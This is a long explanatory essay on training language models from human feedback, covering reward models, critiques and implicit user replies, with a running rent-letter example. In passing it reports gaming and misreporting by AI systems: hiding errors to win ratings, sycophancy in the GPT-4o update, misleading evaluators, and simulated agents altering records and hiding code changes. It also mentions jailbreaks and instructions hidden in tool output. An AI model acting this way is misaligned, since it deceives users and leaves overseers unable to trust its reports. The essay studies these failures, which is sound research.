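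A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs provably ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another option.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters are letting agents and 40 per cent are tenants. They compare three letters: a friendly one that buries the rent rise, a friendly one that opens with it, and a bare notice of the new rent. The agents prefer the letter that buries the rise, then the one that opens with it, then the notice. The tenants prefer the letter that opens with the rise, then the notice, then the one that buries it.

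| Letter | Preferred to buried | Preferred to open | Preferred to notice | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Open | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Notice | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The open letter gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the buried letter to each of the other two. If the developer leaves the notice out of the comparisons, the buried letter wins by 60 to 40, and the reward model's ranking of the two friendly letters reverses even though no rater has changed their mind about them.

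The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the agents pretend to like the open letter least, its Borda count falls to 40 per cent, the notice's rises to 50, and the buried letter wins with 60.

Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families, but most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to 80 per cent of users and ten points more useful to the other 20 per cent. This raises usefulness by an average of 1.2 points per user, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

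Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from them, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average usefulness when disagreement acts like random noise that is the same for every option, but disagreement between rich and poor students isn't noise of that kind.

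Ratings can take better account of strong feelings, because a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares, which minimises the squared errors, learns the average rating of each option. This works only to the extent that people use the scale in the same way, since one person's 2 may be another person's 4. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme views, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

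Separate scores can help if someone records what each one measures. In one experiment, researchers trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful reply higher 52 per cent of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness choices did so less than 4 per cent of the time, but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two ordinary replies. A model trained on both sets, without labels to distinguish them, judged helpfulness fairly well and scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time.

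With labels, a developer could train two reward models and decide how to combine them. For data without labels, the researchers had the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each reply, then ranked replies by the bottom of the range. A reply that one group of raters would love and another would hate therefore ranks low. In the better of two versions, this reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. Predicting a range helped because it measured disagreement between raters, which averaging had hidden.

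### Praise as a message

A learner can also go wrong by treating praise as something to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages about what is right.

Ho and colleagues had participants train virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. After each step, a participant could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between. People often rewarded every step in the right direction, which makes sense if the dog takes a treat to mean "yes, that way". A dog programmed to maximize points could respond differently. If a step forward earns 1 point and a step back loses half a point, the dog can walk back and forth, gaining half a point each time, and never go inside.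 The researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one loop. One six-step loop through the garden earned the dog an average of 1.2 points, where the best treat was worth 1. The researchers also asked whether the dog would enjoy particular mixtures of reward and punishment, so the finding doesn't depend only on the points they assigned to a shock or a biscuit.

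Participants then trained two kinds of learning program. One kind valued each action by the reward it brought plus the rewards it expected later. The other kind treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If treats are likely after correct steps and unlikely after wrong ones, a treat after a step raises the probability of every target behaviour that includes that step.

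In an experiment, 180 participants easily taught the whole task to the programs that treated feedback as evidence. They taught the reward-seeking programs to stay on the path but failed to teach them to enter the house. A simulated teacher that rewarded only the final step and punished wrong turns could train every program, so the task itself was not the obstacle. The human participants kept giving feedback that let the dog collect rewards by repeating a loop, even while they watched it do so.

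RLHF resembles both kinds of program, since its reward model is trained on choices as evidence and its policy is trained to maximise reward. The risk is probably greater when a developer uses praise itself as the reward. If the letting agent praises the assistant each time it fixes a mistake, an assistant that maximises praise over a whole conversation would get more by leaving a few mistakes in the first draft to fix later.

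Neither more praise of the same kind nor splitting the praise into separate scores would remove the incentive. A teacher could praise only the finished letter, but people in these experiments tended not to teach that way. A better remedy is for the learner to infer what the teacher meant by the praise. The experiments used a grid of nine squares, so they don't show how often language models get into such loops.

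### What raters cannot see

A rater can only judge what they notice. If a busy rater skims the letter and misses the rent rise in the last line, they won't mark the assistant down for burying it there, and the tenant might miss it for the same reason.

Lang and colleagues analysed this problem with an assistant that installs software. The user sees a log of what happened, but the assistant can keep error messages out of it. A clean log might mean that the assistant never attempted the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the user is too trusting, training favours hiding errors.

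A similar calculation applies to the rent letter. Suppose the assistant has to check the new rent against the tenancy agreement. A successful check is worth 2, a failed check that the letter admits is worth −1, and a failed check that it leaves out is worth −4. Raters who see no mention of the check believe with probability p that it failed. They therefore value the letter at

p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 6p

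This is more than −1 whenever p is below one half, so training will favour hiding the failure unless raters suspect a failure behind at least half of the letters that don't mention the check.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that people overestimate the learned policy more than the best possible one, which makes the learned policy look better to them. Too much suspicion causes a different fault, overjustification, in which the policy corrects people's underestimates but does the job less well as a result. For example, an assistant might fill the tenant's letter with a list of every check it had made. The researchers proved that a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly the best must have at least one of these faults, provided that what raters see depends only on what happened.

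*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a similar effect with human evaluators. People approved of the model's outputs more often after RLHF, but the outputs were not necessarily more correct. On programming tasks, people's error rate in judging the model's work rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

Collecting more judgements from the same viewpoint can't solve the problem. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user objects to switching them off, even if the learner knows exactly what the user believes. A score for honesty has the same weakness, because the rater bases it on that log.

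Better use of the judgements can sometimes help. Lang and colleagues told the learner what a simulated user could and couldn't see. The learner then found the best action in three out of four cases, though the researchers thought one of these was luck. Standard RLHF found it in none. With real people, a developer would have to know what each rater believed, which is much harder.

A rating can miss consequences that appear only later. The agent may like the friendly letter at first but regret it a month later, when the tenant complains about the hidden rise. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with training on simulated feedback given in hindsight. RLHF produced higher immediate satisfaction, but the hindsight method did better on later ratings and on the actual usefulness of the advice. The same kind of rating can therefore be more informative if people give it after seeing the results.

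### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems with an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

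The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

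A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish an answer that helped from one that merely felt good. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message to their landlord may reward the assistant for agreeing, before the landlord has replied. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Adding thumbs-up ratings seems to have made the overall training signal worse, because they competed with a better signal.

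The same weakness affected the decision to release the update. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their remarks were vague, but they pointed to sycophancy, which none of the tests before release specifically measured. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

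OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, based on people's qualitative judgements if necessary, even when the numbers looked good.

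## What written critiques add

Training changes a model only by adjusting the numbers inside it, so every method for learning from critiques has to turn words into numerical adjustments. The methods differ in how much of the wording affects the result. Tayal and colleagues order these methods by how much they compress the text. The table applies four of them to the letting agent's comment, from least compression to most.

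| Method | What it does with "say the rise first" |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on the critique | Trains the model to write the kind of letter that goes with a given comment |
| Self-distillation | Uses the comment to improve the letter, then trains the model to write that way without the comment |
| Rewarding good reasons | Trains an AI judge to find the fault that the agent found |
| Reduction to a score | Replaces the comment with a number, such as 2 |

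### Training with the whole critique

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping written feedback rather than reducing it to a score. A correct but repetitive answer and a compact one full of typos, for example, might both score 0.8. They trained a model to generate an answer from the critique it received, and call the result a feedback-conditional policy. Bad answers are as usable for training as good ones, because each is paired with a critique that fits it. To use the trained model, people put the comment they would like to give before their request.

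The model is learning this relationship:

P(answer | request, critique) ∝ P(answer | request) × P(critique | request, answer)

Suppose an assistant buries the rent rise in 90 per cent of its letters and opens with it in the other 10 per cent. The agent says "clear from the first line" about 60 per cent of the letters that open with the rise and, through careless reading, about 2 per cent of those that bury it. Letters that open with the rise and get this comment make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent of all letters, and buried ones that get it make up 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8 per cent, so about 77 per cent of the letters with this comment open with the rise. A model that has learned how the comment relates to the letters, and has "clear from the first line" in its prompt, would open with the rise about 77 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

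In a second stage, the model writes answers with a favourable comment in its prompt, receives new comments on those answers, and trains on the answers paired with the new comments. If the prompt says "clear from the first line" but the resulting letter is muddled, the model learns to associate that letter with "muddled".

Luo and colleagues compared the feedback-conditional policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that uses only scores. In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The small language model GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and the scores. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the original model's accuracy averaged 27.0 per cent. The feedback-conditional policy reached 28.8 per cent after its first stage and 38.7 after its second, compared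 with 38.4 for GRPO. Keeping the full text of the comments made little difference to accuracy, at least in mathematics, where a score already conveys most of what matters.

Written comments gave people more control than scores, which can steer a model towards better or worse answers but can't specify that an answer should contain code. On one set of problems, the model got 68.5 per cent right when its prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1 per cent when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23 to 74 per cent.

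When the favourable comments in the prompts praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and was then trained on those answers. Its answers kept getting shorter until the researchers removed comments about length from the prompts.

### Re-scoring an answer word by word

A feedback-conditional policy needs a comment in its prompt every time someone uses it. Self-distillation tries to build the effect of the comment into the model, so that the first draft is already better. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this with a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO):

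1. The model answers a request.
2. Someone or something provides feedback on the answer. This could be an error message from a computer, a critique or a user's next message.
3. The same model goes through its original answer again with the feedback in its prompt. It does not write a new answer. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be now that it has the feedback.
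4. Training moves the model's original probabilities, the ones without the feedback, towards the new ones.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L = sum over positions t of KL( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

Here x is the request, y the answer, f the feedback, and π the model's probabilities for the next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

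KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens i of p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

It is zero when the two sets are the same. Each update treats the probabilities with feedback as a fixed target, because training could otherwise also reduce the difference by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

Suppose the assistant has just written the tenant's name and is about to begin the first sentence. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it has only two options: "Thank", which begins a paragraph of thanks, and "Your", which begins "Your rent will rise". Without feedback, it gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With "say the rise first" in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. This position adds

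0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

to the loss, and training makes "Thank" less likely and "Your" more likely. At the tenant's address, where the comment changes nothing, the two sets of probabilities match and the loss is zero.

The last line is a harder case, because its words are right but come too late. SDPO re-scores each word based on everything before it. If the letter hasn't mentioned the rent before the last line, stating it there is still the best way to continue, so a model that applies the comment correctly should leave those words nearly as likely as before. Most of the correction then falls on the opening, where the letter went wrong.

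GRPO cannot distinguish the correct parts of a letter from the faulty ones. If four letters score 2, 2, 3 and 5, their average is 3, and every token in a letter that scored 2 receives the same adjustment of −1, including the correct date and rent. If all four score 2, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

In one of the paper's examples, the request was for a short program that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The model's new probabilities differed from the old ones mainly in the part of the code that sets where the numbers stop, although nobody had shown it a corrected program.

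Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems, with feedback such as a runtime error, the line that caused it and the input that triggered it. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of the problems. GRPO raised this to 41.2 per cent, and SDPO raised it to 48.8 per cent. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers.

The difference matters most when the model has never succeeded. On nine very hard problems, the researchers trained the model on one problem at a time and allowed 2,750 attempts. SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6 per cent for putting past feedback in the prompt without training. On most of the problems, the model had no success when it first retried with feedback, and the gains came from many small corrections.

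### How much of the gain comes from the words

SDPO both uses richer feedback and gives each token its own adjustment. It also beat GRPO by an average of 70.2 per cent to 66.6 on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. In these tests, the researchers put one of the model's own correct answers in the prompt as feedback on its failed attempts. There were no critiques or error messages, so the 3.6-point advantage came from comparing failures with successes and assigning credit more precisely.

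Two experiments on the programming problems help separate the effects. In one, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's adjustments over each answer, so that every token in an answer received the same adjustment, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still clearly beat GRPO, so giving each token its own credit helps but doesn't explain all of SDPO's advantage over GRPO.

The other experiment varied the feedback. The trained model solved 39.9 per cent of the problems with error messages alone, 42.6 per cent with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3 per cent with both. Adding the error messages to the solutions therefore raised the score by 5.7 points. Without them, SDPO finished only slightly above GRPO's 41.2 per cent, although the GRPO run lasted somewhat longer. Most of SDPO's lead on these problems seems to depend on the error messages, but they helped little on their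 own.

SDPO also depends on how well the model understands feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Learning from a second draft

Another form of self-distillation has the model write a new answer after reading the critique. In the method of Song and colleagues, the model writes a first draft, receives a critique and writes a second draft. Training then makes a good second draft more likely as a response to the original request alone. The weight on each second draft is

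score of the second draft − average score of the first drafts

If the first letters average 2 and a rewritten letter scores 4, the rewritten letter's weight is +2. If rewritten letters were instead compared with one another, and critiques worked so well that every rewritten letter scored 4, each would have a weight of zero and training would stop just when the critiques were most useful.

Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critique. The assistant would learn that a letter like this one gets the comment "say the rise first". Predicting critiques helps when success is rare, because a model that solves one puzzle in a thousand is rewarded only that often but gets a critique every time it fails.

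The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques from a much larger model, then tested its first attempts without giving it critiques. The last two columns show their methods.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Second drafts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
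| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Wider writing tasks, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Including critiques in the prompt during ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO improved second drafts, but first attempts at the logic puzzles reached only 35.2 per cent. Replacing the critiques with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect made the second-draft method less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered. The writing results are the closest to the rent letter, but an AI judge gave the marks, so they may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

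Zhang and colleagues found that models corrected far more of their failed answers when given step-by-step critiques than when told only that an answer was incorrect. They built a training method, Critique-GRPO, on this result. When every attempt at a question fails, the model uses critiques to rewrite its answers. It then trains on both the first attempts and a selection of the rewritten ones.

Across eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions, GRPO averaged 41.2 per cent. Critique-GRPO averaged 44.6 per cent when the critique said only that the answer was incorrect, and 47.1 per cent with step-by-step critiques. The large gap between the two kinds of critique shrank to 2.5 points when the model answered new questions without critiques, so a critique can help a model correct an answer without teaching it much that it can use on other questions.

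The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time. Most of the improvement depended on how the training used the answers rewritten from critiques. Removing GRPO's penalty for straying from the original model raised the average by 1.5 points, training on a randomly chosen rewritten answer added 0.6, and choosing better rewritten answers added 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to tokens in the rewritten answers that the model had given low probability.

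### Rewarding an AI judge for its reasons

AI models wrote the critiques in most of these experiments because human critiques are expensive. Developers can get more from a limited number of human critiques by using them to train a generative reward model, an AI judge that writes an assessment of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually reward the judge for choosing the answer that people chose, but with only two answers, it can be right half the time by guessing.

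Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that AI judges often make the right choice for the wrong reason. In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, prefers the first for its structure, and says both are factually correct. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Critiques were flawed for 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44 per cent of those made by a smaller model built for judging. When the same models solved mathematics problems, right answers with faulty working were very rare, since it is hard to reach the right number by luck.

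To find a way to recognise and reward good reasons, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested three methods against their labels. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was sound, its answers matched their labels 49 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 78 per cent when the model compared all the points in the critique with all those in a person's critique, and to 86 per cent when it compared only the main points. The human critiques evidently contained information that the model could not supply on its own.

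A properly formatted assessment then received a reward of 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and 1 + λ for a right choice with reasons similar enough to the person's, where λ sets how much the reasons count. Most of the 164,000 training comparisons had no human critique, so a second model was trained on those that did to predict the bonus.

Wang and colleagues report that their smaller judge had an average accuracy of 64.8 per cent on seven tests, but the seven scores they list average 63.4. A version trained without the bonus for good reasons averaged 61.6, so the gain from human reasons is about 1.9 points based on the listed scores, rather than the 3.2 points implied by the reported average. They also used each judge to train a language model. AI evaluators preferred the answers of the model trained with the reasons-based judge 52 per cent of the time and those of the other model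 39 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties.

A yes-or-no bonus discards most of what the person wrote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept more of it. They used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a choice. From the critiques, one model learned to list the key points that a good assessment should cover, and another learned to mark each point in the judge's assessment as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in those three categories, the score for the reasons is

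2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one. For example, two letters about rent might differ in three ways that matter: the first hides the rent increase, the second gives the starting date, and the first is warmer. A judge that mentions the hidden increase, omits the date and calls the wrong letter warmer scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. This score adds to the judge's reward only if the judge also chose the right letter.

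The list of points is also used when all the judge's attempts at a comparison end in the wrong choice. The judge then receives the list with its missing and incorrect points marked and tries again. The prompt doesn't reveal that the choice was wrong, so the judge can't succeed merely by switching to the other letter.

| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the right choice only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
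| Also rewarded for matching human reasons, as in the method of Wang and colleagues | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, every method used the same data and starting models. The simpler use of human reasons made almost no difference, while EnGRICH gained about three points. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when Li and colleagues scored reasons only on the 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques, and the Gemma judge then did about as well as it did when trained on choices alone. The gain came mostly from learning from the critiques what to look for and applying it to the other 48,000 comparisons.

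The judge's reasons improved too. Unreliable critiques lay behind 25.8 per cent of the Gemma judge's correct choices without the reward for reasons, and 17.1 per cent with it. AI models did much of the interpretation of human feedback, with one turning the human critiques into lists of points and another grading the results.

An assistant trained under either kind of judge still gets only a verdict, without the judge's reasons. Scoring each step of an answer separately partly remedies this by showing where the fault is, though it still leaves out the judge's explanation. Tayal and colleagues report that this works substantially better on reasoning tasks than giving the whole answer one score.

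### When the critique is wrong

A misleading critique can give a model exact instructions for a bad change, whereas a misleading score only pushes it in a poor direction. Suppose the agent writes, "leave the rent until the end, so they read the nice part first". SDPO would make the assistant more likely to put the rent increase at the end, because its loss measures only how far the comment changes the model's probabilities, not whether the new letter is better. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback.

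Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. They point to earlier evidence that incorrect feedback can make models sycophantic even when nobody intends harm. They also describe attacks in which someone hides instructions in the output of a tool the model uses. A comment can have a strong effect. With an unfavourable one in its prompt, the feedback-conditional policy solved 17.1 per cent of problems, compared with 63.8 per cent for the original model before any of this training.

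Less expert feedback can still be useful. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate both professional reviewers and ordinary users, who made comments such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". In a simpler version of their training, the average mathematics score was 35.3 per cent with reviewer-style comments and 32.8 per cent with user-style comments, both well above the original 27.0. The user-style comments were vaguer than the reviewers' but not designed to mislead.

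One safeguard is to test the result of a critique before learning from it. In Song's method, a rewritten letter that scores 1 when the first drafts averaged 2 gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely. EnGRICH keeps a judge's second attempt only if it reaches the choice people made. Critique-GRPO also scores rewritten answers, which may help explain why it works even though many step-by-step critiques are faulty. But when a model writes those critiques, its verdict also determines the score, so an error in the critique can carry over into the score.

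These safeguards need a score more reliable than the critique. A computer can provide one for a program or a sum. In the rent example, an agent who asks for the rent rise to go last in the letter will probably also rate that version highly, so the mistake will pass the check. A rating from a tenant might catch it.

### From better answers to values

Most of these results come from programming, mathematics and logic puzzles, where success means a correct answer. The others come from measures of writing quality or agreement with people's choices. A model could do well on all of these tests without learning why a tenant should see a rent increase immediately.

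Critiques often say what to do without saying what matters. *How to Talk So AI Will Learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell a learner how to act ("Put the rent rise in the first line"), from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable ("People should see bad news straight away"). The researchers used a mathematical model to show that instructions work better when the learner has little independence, and descriptions work better when it will have to act on its own in new situations. They also proposed a learner that works out people's preferences by reasoning about why they said what they did. In an experiment, it recovered preferences from what participants wrote.

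By this account, "say the rise first" is good feedback for an assistant that only writes rent letters, but an assistant that will also write the clinic's letter about a test result needs to know why the rise should come first.

Anthropic researchers have used a method called model spec midtraining to test how reasons affect what a model does in new cases. A model spec is a document that sets out the values a developer wants a model to have, and midtraining takes place between a model's general training on text and its later fine-tuning. They trained each model on one of two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then fine-tuned all the models identically on those preferences.

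The researchers next asked the models about political opinions and about unfamiliar items in fields such as literature, transport and art. Each model tended to express the values in its own spec, even though the examples of behaviour were the same. Models trained on a spec but not on the cheese preferences generalised less well than models trained on both, so the reasons worked best together with examples.

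The result fits Anthropic's earlier finding that examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour much more when they included the values at stake. Explanations don't always have the intended effect, though. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a model trained on documents in favour of cheating behaved worse than other cheating models.

The reasons in all three experiments came from documents or model-written answers, not from people's critiques of what a model had just done. A direct test would give two groups of models the same ratings but only one group the raters' reasons, then compare how the groups behave in unfamiliar situations.

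Those situations would have to be varied. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but in later work on its alignment blog, AI agents in a broader range of simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

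## What users' ordinary replies reveal

People rarely write critiques for the assistants they use. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up. The rest still react to the answers they get. The letting agent might ask for the new rent at the top, repeat the request in different words, say thanks, or close the window and write the letter by hand.

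These reactions are implicit feedback, meaning they carry information about quality even though the person did not intend to teach. The same words can be a deliberate critique in one setting and implicit feedback in another. A rater who writes "say the rise first" is trying to improve the assistant's letters. An agent who types it at work wants to send this one letter, so they have no reason to explain why the rise should come first or to mention a wrong date that is quicker to correct by hand.

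Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. They looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. In a larger set of 88,920 conversations labelled by GPT-4, Wang and colleagues found dissatisfied users in about 12 per cent and satisfied users in 5 per cent.

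### Turning the next message into a lesson

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on such messages with SDPO, the method that uses feedback to re-score an answer word by word. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. The same model then re-scores its answer with the complaint in its prompt, labelled as a future message from the user. The words after "YES" become less likely, so the model learns to stop there without anyone having to label the user as pleased or annoyed.

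The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 logged conversations between real users and older GPT models. In one run, they used conversations that other researchers had selected for containing complaints, corrections or similar signals, which appear in only about 3 per cent of conversations. In another, they picked conversations at random.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
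|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data cost nothing to label. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved its score from 37.9 to 46.1 on general requests but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard ones. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the logged answers, its score on general requests dropped to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' replies, not the logged answers.

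Replies unrelated to the answer do little harm. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the adjustments were close to zero everywhere. Occasionally, though, a change of subject produced slightly positive adjustments, so an agent who gives up on the rent letter and moves on to another job could slightly reinforce the failed letter.

### When a complaint says little about the request

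Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from the content of complaints. They collected requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback, then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer them again. It was given either the original request alone or the request along with the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests.

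Including the complaint usually raised scores on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers. With conversations from the WildChat dataset, Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. But including the complaint lowered scores on WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users. Vicuna's score fell from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. With conversations from a second dataset, both models' WildBench scores fell less, and only Vicuna's MTBench score rose.

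Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Lessons aimed at particular failures may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. Alternatively, users' requests in WildBench are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. For example, a user asks for a letter about the rent and then writes "two sentences, please, I'm texting it". A model trained to answer the first request with two sentences wrongly learns that such letters should be that short, and will serve the next user badly if they have asked for a full page.

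A further comparison favours the second explanation. The researchers had a reward model choose between the two kinds of new answer. Given only the original request, it chose the answer written with the complaint in 19 per cent of cases. When it was also given the complaint, that figure rose to 48 per cent. The complaints evidently contained information about what these users wanted next, and much of it was not in the request.

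Kleine Buening and colleagues may have done better because they adjusted individual tokens instead of having the model imitate a whole new answer. But they also used newer models, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered. Their results on hard requests were also mixed.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate what a model should always do from what one user wanted. Their system, SLIFT, splits each reply into parts and compares each part with the original request. Suppose a letting agent replies to a draft letter, "The new rent is £950, not £905. Add a line about the garden. And when is my next viewing?" Every acceptable letter must state the right rent, so the first part is a "Fix". Only some acceptable letters mention the garden, so the second is a "Spec", an optional refinement. The question about the viewing is "Null"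 because it gives no direction for improving the letter.

The system then learns from each kind of part differently. One set of added parameters learns the Fixes as default behaviour, using a version of SDPO. A second set, trained on the Specs, takes the request and the finished draft and either leaves the draft alone or proposes a change. The system learns nothing from Null parts. In real conversations processed with Qwen3-8B, only 19 per cent of the parts were Fixes, the kind that supports changing the model's defaults, while 43 per cent were Specs and 38 per cent were Null.

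With another model, Ministral3-14B, the full system scored 69.7 per cent on following explicit instructions. Learning Fixes and Specs together as defaults lowered the score to 67.6. Removing the examples that teach the second set of parameters to leave a good draft alone lowered it to 57.6, a failure much like the one Liu and colleagues suspected. On new requests from real users, however, the gain was only about one percentage point, as judged by a reward model.

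One reason may be the quality of the feedback. An AI annotator checked whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, actionable and helpful in diagnosing the fault. Feedback from simulated users met all four criteria in 97.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 50.4 per cent for feedback from real users. Experiments with simulated users, which include several of those below, may therefore make learning from replies look easier than it is.

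### Learning only that someone complained

Developers can avoid reading too much into a complaint by using little more than the fact that the user complained. DRIFT, a method from Wang and colleagues, pairs the answer that drew the complaint with a new answer written by the model being trained. It then uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the new answer. Each round, the model writes new preferred answers, while the rejected ones stay the same.

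This raised Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds, and its win rate on general requests from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter version also improved. The model normally had the complaint in its prompt when it wrote the new answer, but leaving the complaint out made only a small difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which answers had failed.

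DRIFT never checks that the new answer is better than the one the user complained about. If a user says an honest letter is too blunt, DRIFT treats that letter as an example to avoid. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic output or successful jailbreaks, but neither test measures flattery.

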